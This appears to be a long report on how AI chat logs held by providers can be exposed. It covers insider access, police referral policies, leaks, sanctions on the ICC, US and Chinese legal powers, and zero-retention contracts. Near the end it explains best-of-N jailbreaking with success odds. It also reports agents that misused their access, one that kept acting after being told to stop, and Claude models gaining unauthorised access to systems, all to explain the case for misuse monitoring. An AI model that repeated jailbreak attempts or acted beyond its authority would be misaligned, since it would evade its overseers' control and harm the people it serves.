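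One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. In January 2025 it advertised for another at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a "secret" clearance, but some technical skills were "nice to have".

The systems held unclassified data that directly supports military operations. A week later, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement on a cloud service for civilian agencies, including parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, where the merger official's American counterparts work, had used that service for its investigations and lawsuits.

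### Why the escorts were a weak control

Escorts usually could not tell what a command would do. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said they would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious. He thought an escort provided "a recording and a witness". That helps investigators afterwards and may deter a careful spy, but it does not stop a malicious command from running.

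US standards for maintenance in secure offices require escorts to be technically qualified as well as security-cleared. Microsoft adapted this practice to the cloud without ensuring that its escorts could judge the engineers' work. This was a greater risk because Chinese officials have broad legal powers to collect data, and an engineer in China would find it hard to refuse them.

Microsoft had other safeguards, including audit logs, automated code checks and an internal review of requests called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop escorting, said these left minimal risk. Nobody has shown that an engineer in China stole data or sabotaged a system. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because an escort who cannot recognise an attack would not report one.

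The government's supervision failed more clearly. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention that some were foreigners working in China. Microsoft had hired and paid Kratos, the firm that assessed its security, as the government's rules allow. It had demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denies that its customers buy approval.

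The Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency, accepted the plan. In a 2026 ProPublica podcast, the outlet's reporter recalled that when she asked about escorts, an agency spokesman consulted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew of them. Federal reviewers also complained in 2024 that another large Microsoft cloud product lacked detailed security documentation, but the government authorised it anyway, according to *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026).

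### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the first report, and indicated it would do the same for civilian agencies. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft, an outside audit of its escort program, and an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security (ProPublica). A letter of concern is milder than a cure notice, which can lead to contract termination.

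In September the department limited work on its cloud systems to "personnel from non-adversarial countries". It required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give others access to. Providers must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed (ProPublica).

Congress then wrote the ban into the annual defence policy law, which President Trump signed in December (Dudley and Burke, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, 2025). The law denies people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The ban applies even when a US citizen supervises them, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025).

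Hegseth had said that foreign engineers from any country should never have access, and Senator Tom Cotton had called for a law excluding all non-citizens. The ban is narrower, and in August 2025 the department still considered escorted engineers from some countries a possible "acceptable risk", provided that they could view systems but not operate them. View-only access is a sensible defence against sabotage, but it does little for confidentiality, because an engineer can learn which military option a commander prefers just by reading the document.

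The law required Hegseth to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026. A month after that deadline, the Pentagon still would not tell ProPublica whether its investigation had found anything.

### Who can open a stored prompt

Reviewers at AI providers pose a more direct risk than the engineers in China because their job includes reading users' text. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, by Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), compiles the policies six American companies had in October 2026.

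xAI's consumer terms are among the broadest on staff access. Its authorised personnel may review chats to improve product features, investigate security incidents and misuse, and meet legal obligations. If Trump questioned Grok through an ordinary consumer account, an employee could therefore read the chat for product development, which has nothing to do with misuse. Grok inside X, Musk's social network, comes under X's policies instead.

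OpenAI's employees and specialised contractors can have access to stored API data, according to the terms that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. In May OpenAI changed the terms for business workspaces so that the customer's administrators can view, export and delete any user's conversations (ConductAtlas). A ministry's IT staff could therefore read the minister's chats. This access would help the ministry investigate leaks, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak the chats.

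In the policy passages that Cheon and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not promise to record each time an employee opens a chat, or to show customers such a record. The companies may well keep access logs internally. OpenAI has passed a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's security controls (OpenAI), but companies generally pay for these audits themselves, as Microsoft paid Kratos. After the escort affair, the Pentagon demanded a log of each foreign engineer's commands. A regulator with a standard ChatGPT contract has no obvious way to get a similar list of the OpenAI employees who opened its chats.

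### Insiders who misused their access

Access logs can identify a disloyal employee but may not stop him in time. In 2015 Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who maintained Twitter's systems, looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi Arabia, according to American prosecutors. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help a government identify an anonymous critic. Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of the accounts.

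Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia that December, a day after Twitter confronted him, and has not stood trial. His colleague Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, had accepted a luxury watch and money from a Saudi official. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes.

Neither man had a job that required him to look up dissidents. A provider can reduce this risk by refusing access to anyone without an assigned case. Microsoft does this on Azure by requiring a manager's approval for each reviewer. But a foreign service could still recruit the reviewer or the manager. An official's chat would be more valuable to that service than an email address, because it shows the content of the decision.

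Using contractors gives data access to people whom the provider supervises less closely. In 2019 a contractor who transcribed Google Assistant recordings gave more than 1,000 of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, whose journalists identified some of the speakers. The contractor wanted to expose how much Google's reviewers could hear. Google said the leak broke its security rules. The recordings were detached from users' accounts, as Google's consumer Gemini chats are before outside reviewers see them, but people had said their own names and addresses in them.

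### When a provider tells the police

A reviewer can also pass a chat to the police without a warrant or request, which Cheon and colleagues call proactive referral. OpenAI gives the most detailed account of this process. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context and consider the user's relevant behaviour over time. They investigate further if they see signs of serious harm, and notify the police if they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

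The hardest decision is where to set that threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account whose owner had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. Staff had reviewed the chats but found no credible and imminent plan, so they did not tell the police. In February 2026 the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI then wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had made its criteria more flexible. It promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders (OpenAI). *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, explains that OpenAI may refer a user even if they have not stated a target, means or time.

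The new policy might have led to a warning about Tumbler Ridge, but it will also get more people reported to the police over things they never meant to do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had written to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Police arrested her for making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary.

The table compares the grounds for referral in the four companies' policies, as Cheon and colleagues reproduce them.

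| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds in the policy | Imminent and credible risk to others; a broader clause adds rights, property and breaches of its terms | Serious harm to a person or property; otherwise its sole discretion | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Rights and property, or anyone's personal safety |
| Who decides | Trained staff | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
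| Who may receive the chat | Police | Governments, police and others | Anyone outside Google | "Others" |
| Notice to the user afterwards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's policy looks strictest only if its safety notice overrides the broader clause in its privacy policy, and the company has not stated which prevails. The three researchers who rated the documents initially gave priority to the broad clauses, and on that reading none of the six companies limits referral to threats to life. They then changed their rule and rated OpenAI as the exception. They agreed on 41 of 48 points in their final ratings, but this shows only that they applied the same instructions consistently. The companies' practices may also differ from their documents.

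Cheon and colleagues propose that companies should normally refer a chat to the police only if it shows an imminent threat of serious physical harm to an identifiable target. They would allow an exception for concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack whose date is unknown. Under their proposal, a person would make the decision, the police would receive only the necessary information, and the company would tell the user once the danger has passed. A court would have to separately approve any use of the chat to punish the user for the chat itself.

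These rules suit a person confiding in a chatbot better than an official at work. A prosecutor who pastes in a gunman's messages, or a military planner who asks how to attack a building, may use the same words as someone planning a murder. A careful procedure would keep both out of police files, but a reviewer might read the surrounding chats before clearing them, and would then know about the prosecution or the operation. Public officials also benefit from referral, since people who plan violence often threaten them. An institution can keep that protection and reduce the exposure by agreeing in advance with its provider on how reviewers should handle its flagged chats. Preferably, reviewers would contact the institution's own security staff first.

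### Breaches and leaks since 2025

Most known leaks of AI chats have come from small companies, add-ons and sharing features. The table gives well-documented examples from 2025 and early 2026.

| Date | Service | What outsiders could see | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot | Over a million lines of logs, including chat text | Database open to the internet |
| July 2025 | McDonald's hiring chatbot, from Paradox.ai | Applicants' chats and contact details, in up to 64 million records | The password "123456" and a software flaw |
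| July 2025 | ChatGPT | Thousands of chats that users had shared | An option that let search engines list them |
| August 2025 | Grok | More than 370,000 shared chats | Shared pages that search engines could list |
| November 2025 | Mixpanel, an analytics contractor for OpenAI | API customers' names and email addresses, but no chats | Intrusion |
| December 2025 | Urban VPN and related browser extensions | Chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others, from software with about 8 million users | Extensions copied the chats |
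| Early 2026 | Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app | About 300 million messages | Badly configured database |

Security researchers found the open databases and the McDonald's flaw, so criminals may never have read those chats. None of these cases involved an intruder in the main chat stores of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. This supports the view that large providers protect their logs better than small suppliers do.

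Shorter retention would not have prevented some of these exposures. DeepSeek's exposed logs went back only about three weeks, so a 30-day deletion rule would not have removed them. The browser extensions took chats from the user's computer, where the provider's retention period has no effect. A regulator could guard against such leaks by controlling which extensions its staff install and turning off public sharing.

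Large providers have lost government data in other ways. In 2023 Chinese hackers entered cloud mailboxes that Microsoft ran for senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A federal review board blamed Microsoft's security lapses. Copilot prompts are now stored in the same kind of mailbox, so a similar intrusion today might also expose the questions an ambassador asked Copilot while drafting a cable.

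### Has official deliberation leaked from a provider's logs?

There seems to be no publicly known case of someone stealing a public institution's deliberations from an AI provider's logs. This is only limited reassurance, because a spy who copies a chat has no reason to publish it, the customer can't see when a provider's employee reads one, and a provider that discovers either may tell only the customer. The Pentagon's silence about its own investigation shows how little the public might learn.

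In the closest known case, OpenAI published details in February 2026 of requests that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had made to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help the user plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on wider covert operations against critics at home and abroad.

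If OpenAI was right about the user, its staff read a police force's internal reporting and disclosed it publicly. The disclosure served the public by warning the targets of a covert campaign, and OpenAI had to keep and read the prompts to make it. But many governments run covert influence campaigns, and an officer who drafts one in ChatGPT is relying on OpenAI's staff to judge his government's campaign differently from this one.

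## The International Criminal Court and Microsoft: compulsion by states

OpenAI chose to publish what the Chinese user had typed, but a state can also force a provider to hand over prompts or to stop serving a customer. The best-known case of lost service involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people accused of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel and the United States are not members of the court. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on its officials, and the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person without a licence.

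### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (quoted in De Martin, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, mailing list post). Khan's British bank had also blocked his accounts.

On May 28, Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It added that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated this to journalists.

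The two accounts are compatible, because the Associated Press wrote about Khan's mailbox and Microsoft about the whole court. They leave open who disconnected him. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made that decision, not Microsoft. The MP Martin Wrigley objected that Khan had no reason to give up his account and must have lost it because of the sanctions. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Milward's answer that the court can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's IT service decides whether a member's email works.

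Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft also repeated its earlier statement that it had been in contact throughout. Unless someone publishes the correspondence from early 2025, outsiders cannot tell whether the court acted freely or because Microsoft would otherwise have had to act.

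### Losing a service and losing a secret

The case shows that an official can lose a service because of a foreign government's sanctions. Nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft gave Khan's messages to the US government, and the sanctions did not require it to. They restricted dealings with him, and a demand for his mail would have needed a separate legal order.

Both powers depend on the provider being subject to American law, but an institution needs a separate defense against each. Khan noticed at once that his email had stopped. If Microsoft had copied his mailbox for an investigator, he might never have learned of it. A spare email system in another country would have let him keep working but would not have protected the messages Microsoft already held. Encryption under the court's own keys could have protected some of those messages but would not have kept the service running.

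The court also depended on American companies to handle evidence. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) points out that the main partners in Project Harmony, the prosecutor's evidence platform, were Microsoft and two firms closely tied to it, one of them Accenture. If prosecutors use AI to search evidence and the supplier withdraws during an investigation, they lose the tool, and the supplier may still hold the searches they ran.

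The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, can subpoena companies about their dealings with people on its sanctions list. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), the notice that added the ICC itself to that list, also announced that a freight company would pay $175,015 to settle several alleged violations, including failing for six months to answer a subpoena fully. A subpoena to one of the court's suppliers would more likely concern contracts and payments than the text of judges' drafts.

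### The court changes its software

In October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from the German state-owned company ZenDiS. Germany set up the company in 2022 to make public bodies less dependent on foreign technology (Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025)). By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, described the changes as part of a "buffer" against sanctions. The court had also paid its staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance.

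On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate" (Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)). But OFAC issued four licences the same day. One allows telecommunications, cloud services and support for enterprise software. Another allows most of the court's routine operations until April 7, 2027 (Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026)).

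Microsoft could therefore probably have kept serving the court lawfully, and the court might have managed without the switch for a while. That does not make the switch a mistake, because the office that issued the licences can withdraw them. The State Department has said that the 180 days are meant to give the court's member countries time to show progress on American complaints, so the United States is using the court's ability to operate as leverage.

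US sanctions can also affect European suppliers. The Russian trade site CNews reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch company that sold the court cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts in September 2026, before the new sanctions took effect. A European company can have American customers, banks or suppliers, and may not want to risk losing them for one client. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), thinks Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot". If he is right, other institutions should expect similar treatment.

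### How American authorities can demand prompts

Investigators who want data from an American email or cloud company use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires stronger justification for more revealing data. The table lists the Act's main instruments alongside section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which intelligence agencies use.

| Demand | Who approves it | What the government needs | What it can obtain |
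|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, grand jury or agency, without a judge | Relevance to an investigation | Name, contact and payment details, login times, IP addresses |
| Court order under the 1986 Act | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other account records, but in practice not the text of messages |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Stored messages and files |
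| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence; a secret court reviews the programme each year but not each target | A foreign target outside the United States and a foreign intelligence purpose | Messages, including new ones as they arrive |

It is unclear whether the 1986 Act covers chatbots, a question Cheon and colleagues left open. The answer matters most to foreigners. If the Act did not apply, Americans could still invoke the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, though courts have often weakened it for information that people share with a company. A Dutch judge in The Hague generally could not invoke it, and a prosecutor might argue that a subpoena was enough to get the text of her chats.

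In October 2025 Forbes reported that investigators had obtained ChatGPT data with what it called the first known federal warrant for a user's prompts. The administrator of a child-abuse site had told an undercover agent some things he had typed into ChatGPT. The agents knew the prompts and wanted to find the account behind them. The same method would work on a phrase from a leaked cabinet paper if someone suspected that a minister had drafted the paper with a chatbot.

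Under the 1986 Act, an investigator can also require a provider by letter, without going to a judge, to preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. If the letter arrives on day 29 of a 30-day retention period, the provider must keep the log while the investigator seeks a warrant. A judge can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about a demand if a warning might endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously harm the investigation. When Microsoft challenged such gag orders in 2016, it said that it had received 2,576 of them in 18 months and that about two-thirds had no end date. The Justice Department then told its prosecutors to limit most gag orders to a year, and Microsoft dropped the case.

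The department also advises prosecutors to ask an organisation for its data before going to its cloud company, unless this would harm the investigation. An institution that is not under suspicion therefore has a fair chance of learning of a criminal inquiry before its cloud company does. The advice is an internal policy and does not bind intelligence agencies.

### Data stored abroad: the CLOUD Act

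In 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data stored abroad, and an appeals court in New York agreed in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The Supreme Court dismissed the Dublin case as moot a few weeks later.

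Under the CLOUD Act, investigators still need the same warrant or subpoena that they would need for data stored in the United States, but the provider's duty to hand over data no longer depends on where the server is. That duty can also fall on a foreign company that does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it.

### Section 702 and foreign officials

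A warrant is poorly suited to learning what a foreign government is thinking. An official in Brussels who asks a chatbot for the weak points in a draft merger decision commits no crime, so an American judge should refuse a warrant for her chat.

Section 702 has no such requirement. It lets the government collect the communications of non-Americans reasonably believed to be abroad, with help from American providers, to gather foreign intelligence. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American foreign policy, which covers much of what a foreign ministry's staff type. The government had about 292,000 targets under the section in 2024. That year Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help, and an AI provider almost certainly falls within it.

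A 2022 order by President Joe Biden ruled out collecting foreign companies' commercial secrets to give American firms an advantage. It is unclear whether that rule would have protected a regulator's reasoning about two companies, because the reasoning belongs to the regulator rather than to the companies. A president can also change such an order without Congress.

Congress renewed section 702 in April 2024 for two years, so it came up for renewal again in April 2026. Collection does not stop when that deadline passes, because the yearly certifications that the secret court reviews stay in force until they expire. One approved in early 2026 would run into 2027 even without a renewal. A foreign ministry choosing an AI service in December 2026 therefore has to plan as if the power applies to it.

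Short retention also protects less against this power than against a warrant. A warrant for stored data covers only what the provider still has, while a section 702 directive can require the provider to pass on a target's messages as they arrive, before they are due for deletion. The public does not know whether the government has used such a directive on an AI provider.

### How a provider can contest an order

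The provider can refuse a demand that is too broad or cites the wrong law, and ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. The CLOUD Act also lets a provider object within 14 days if its customer is neither American nor living in the United States and obeying would risk breaking another country's law. The judge then weighs both countries' interests. This procedure is available only if the other country has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. The European Union opened talks on one in 2019 but does not seem to have concluded them, so a provider defending a French ministry's data has to rely on older and vaguer principles of respect between courts.

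Providers can also challenge a section 702 directive, but only in secret. In 2007 and 2008, Yahoo fought a similar demand made under section 702's predecessor and lost. Documents released in 2014 showed that the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

The institution whose chats are at stake is usually absent from these proceedings. Its claims might be stronger than the provider's, since a foreign government could plead immunity and an American agency could plead privilege, but it can raise them only if somebody tells it about the order. To contest the order, the provider has to spend its own money and risk its goodwill in Washington for a customer who may never know.

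Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft was willing to defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end", and that its contracts commit it to supporting them. The Dublin case makes this promise credible, because Microsoft spent more than four years litigating over one mailbox. The case also shows the promise's limit, because Congress changed the law while Microsoft was winning.

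### China's intelligence law and DeepSeek

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. Another article lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. Some scholars of Chinese law regard the first article as a general statement of duty and note that it applies only "in accordance with law". That reading is fair, but it should do little to reassure a foreign customer, because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge an excessive demand, and nobody publishes figures on how often the agencies make demands.

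The law matters for AI because of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data, including their prompts, on servers in China. In April 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator found that the app had also sent the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the app's design. The regulator thought sending prompts was unnecessary for this, and DeepSeek stopped sending them.

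These findings show that prompts reached China and a second company there, but not that Chinese intelligence read them. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence. Many governments banned the app from official devices without waiting for such evidence. The risk comes from DeepSeek's service rather than its models, which are open-weight, so anyone can run them on hardware outside China without sending prompts to the company.

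The United States gives providers more ways to refuse than China does, and it gives the public more information. The difference is smaller for a foreign official whom American intelligence has targeted. No judge reviews her case individually, she doesn't learn that she is a target, and the court that supervises the programme meets in secret. A European government may still reasonably prefer American providers, because the United States is an ally and its companies sue their own government. But this preference depends partly on the alliance, and during the committee's hearing the chair, Liam Byrne, reminded Milward that the Americans "were threatening to invade Greenland".

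### What government-request figures show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish counts of government requests for user data. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 requests and disclosed information from 132 accounts, according to Forbes. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users that December, so OpenAI disclosed information from roughly one account for every 2.3 million weekly users. The numbers have probably risen since, as both the user base and investigators' interest have grown. Officials whose work interests governments are also far more likely than the average user to be the subject of a request.

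Microsoft receives tens of thousands of government requests for data a year across all its services. According to its reports, it has usually disclosed content in only a few percent of them and account details alone in more than half. Google has in recent years produced some data in roughly four out of five requests, but that rate does not distinguish the text of messages from a name and address. A ministry cannot tell from either company's overall total how many requests concerned Copilot or Gemini rather than email.

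The reports contain the least detail on intelligence powers, which matter most to foreign officials. American law allows companies to give the number of national security orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. They must also wait 540 days before counting the first order for a new product, such as a chatbot. The number of orders also doesn't show how many accounts they cover. In some half-years, Google has reported fewer than 500 FISA requests for content, covering tens of thousands of accounts.

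The provider's figures do not include requests made directly to the customer, and the reports do not identify whose accounts were involved. If a foreign state obtained a finance minister's chats just before a budget, the disclosure would appear in the reports only as one more account.

### Does storing data in Europe solve the problem?

Many European institutions ask providers to keep their data in Europe, and providers advertise that they do. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

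His answer follows from the CLOUD Act. Microsoft France's American parent controls the company's European data centres, so an American court can order it to produce the data stored there. This can conflict with EU data protection law, which does not recognise a foreign court's order as sufficient grounds for a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. The conflict gives a provider a stronger reason to contest the order, which is a real benefit of European storage, but it does not determine which law the provider will break if it loses.

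Choosing a storage region also does not guarantee that all data stays there. OpenAI offers API customers ten storage regions, but it promises to run the model inside the chosen region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British, Canadian or Japanese ministry that chooses its own country may have its prompts processed and temporarily stored elsewhere. Account details, usage statistics and support requests can leave any region, and the timing of officials' use can be revealing even without the text.

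A European provider has no American parent company, and a small one with no American business is much harder for the US government to reach. But other states have similar powers. In 2024 Canadian police ordered OVHcloud, a French company, to produce data about customers whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud argued that French law allowed it to hand over the data only through official channels between the two governments. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld the order because the company did business in Canada. The EU has also passed rules, due to apply from August 2026, that let a prosecutor in one member state send an order directly to a provider in another. A Dutch court that moves its logs to Germany may therefore make them easier for a Hungarian prosecutor to request, though a judge has to approve orders for content.

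The providers reply that location was never the main protection. Milward told the MPs that a government's data are equally secure wherever they are stored, and that customers can add their own encryption. Microsoft has also set up a European governance structure to supervise its services there. Amazon says that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the American government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. This counts in the providers' favour, although a company under a secret order might be unable to correct such a statement if it became untrue.

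Encryption is their best argument, because a provider without the keys can hand over only scrambled text. An AI model, however, normally needs readable text to answer, so the keys protect the saved chat but not the prompt while the provider is processing it. Milward also offered Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that customers can run disconnected for certain work. A disconnected system sends Microsoft no data that it could disclose, and it would keep working for a while if Washington ordered the company to stop service.

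## Anthropic's 30-day rule: what zero-retention contracts promise

An institution that cannot disconnect its AI service from the provider can instead ask the provider to store nothing. A provider with no log cannot hand one to an investigator or lose it to an intruder, which is why the preservation order in the Times lawsuit did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers. But providers can change their terms, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. The replacement it launched in November depends on a log that the customer keeps.

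### From the June rule to the November beta

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, and is open to all customers, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform that offers the models, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has since extended it to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

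Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected only organisations with zero-retention terms, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. To use the new models, they had to turn on retention for a particular workspace (a separately managed part of their account) or, on Microsoft's Azure, open a separate subscription. They could also keep using other Claude models under their zero-retention terms. A regulator might reasonably have done that, since finding weak points in a draft decision probably doesn't require a model capable of sophisticated cyberattacks.

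CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, health providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because storing proprietary data with the provider conflicted with privacy rules. OpenAI responded to their complaint first, previewing Private Safety Processing on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this system with Anthropic's rule. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until EFS was ready.

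OpenAI began giving its system to API customers in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective. Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on November 23, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026). EFS is now in public beta and works on Anthropic's own API platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet on Microsoft's. Eligible customers can still use the temporary zero-retention offer for their internal applications, though Anthropic may change or withdraw it. The offer names the Fable models but not Mythos.

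These offers do little for an official who uses an ordinary chat window. At Anthropic, zero retention covers certain commercial products, such as the API and the coding tool Claude Code on Enterprise plans. Claude's enterprise chat product keeps prompts under standard terms, although Anthropic has promised to support EFS there too. OpenAI's system excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. So an institution that wants zero retention for its staff usually has to build or buy software that sends their prompts through the API.

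### Misuse that one request does not show

A provider can screen each request as it arrives without keeping logs, and both companies do this for zero-retention customers. They argue that such screening is no longer enough, because some misuse is visible only across many requests.

In one of Anthropic's examples, best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

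1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

A safeguard that stops 99 percent of attempts nearly always fails against someone who keeps trying. But Anthropic could probably catch repeated attempts without storing any text, because it keeps classifier results even for zero-retention customers and could count the blocked requests.

The argument is stronger when no single request looks suspicious. OpenAI describes a series of questions that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest someone is preparing a cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, delegated parts of the attack to other agents and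 kept stolen passwords between sessions. A classifier that scored each request separately could easily have mistaken many of them for routine network administration.

Thieves can also use an honest customer's account. Anthropic writes in its September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that some misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are hard to detect without knowing what normal use looks like. This should matter to public institutions. A land registry is unlikely to attack anyone with Claude, but an intruder who steals its API key could do so in the registry's name.

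The danger can also come from the model. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. On July 30 Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An agent's task can take hundreds of requests, and a monitor must review several of them to detect that the agent has gone beyond its instructions.

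All this supports keeping some text for some time, but the case for 30 days is weaker. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 30 days rather than seven, or say how many attacks the log helped it catch over the summer. An attacker can also work slowly or divide the job between providers. Still, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He thinks the companies disagree only about how much raw text the provider needs.

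### What customers objected to

Under the June rule, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations by default. After an automated flag, a small group of approved reviewers could open them, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and see a record of accesses. Anthropic's general privacy policy doesn't promise this.

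These measures limit how many outsiders may read a flagged document, but many customers work under rules that allow no outside readers. Anthropic's announcement mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which only trained and authorised staff may see. Customers also objected to the paperwork, since a bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients, amend its contracts and audit the new supplier.

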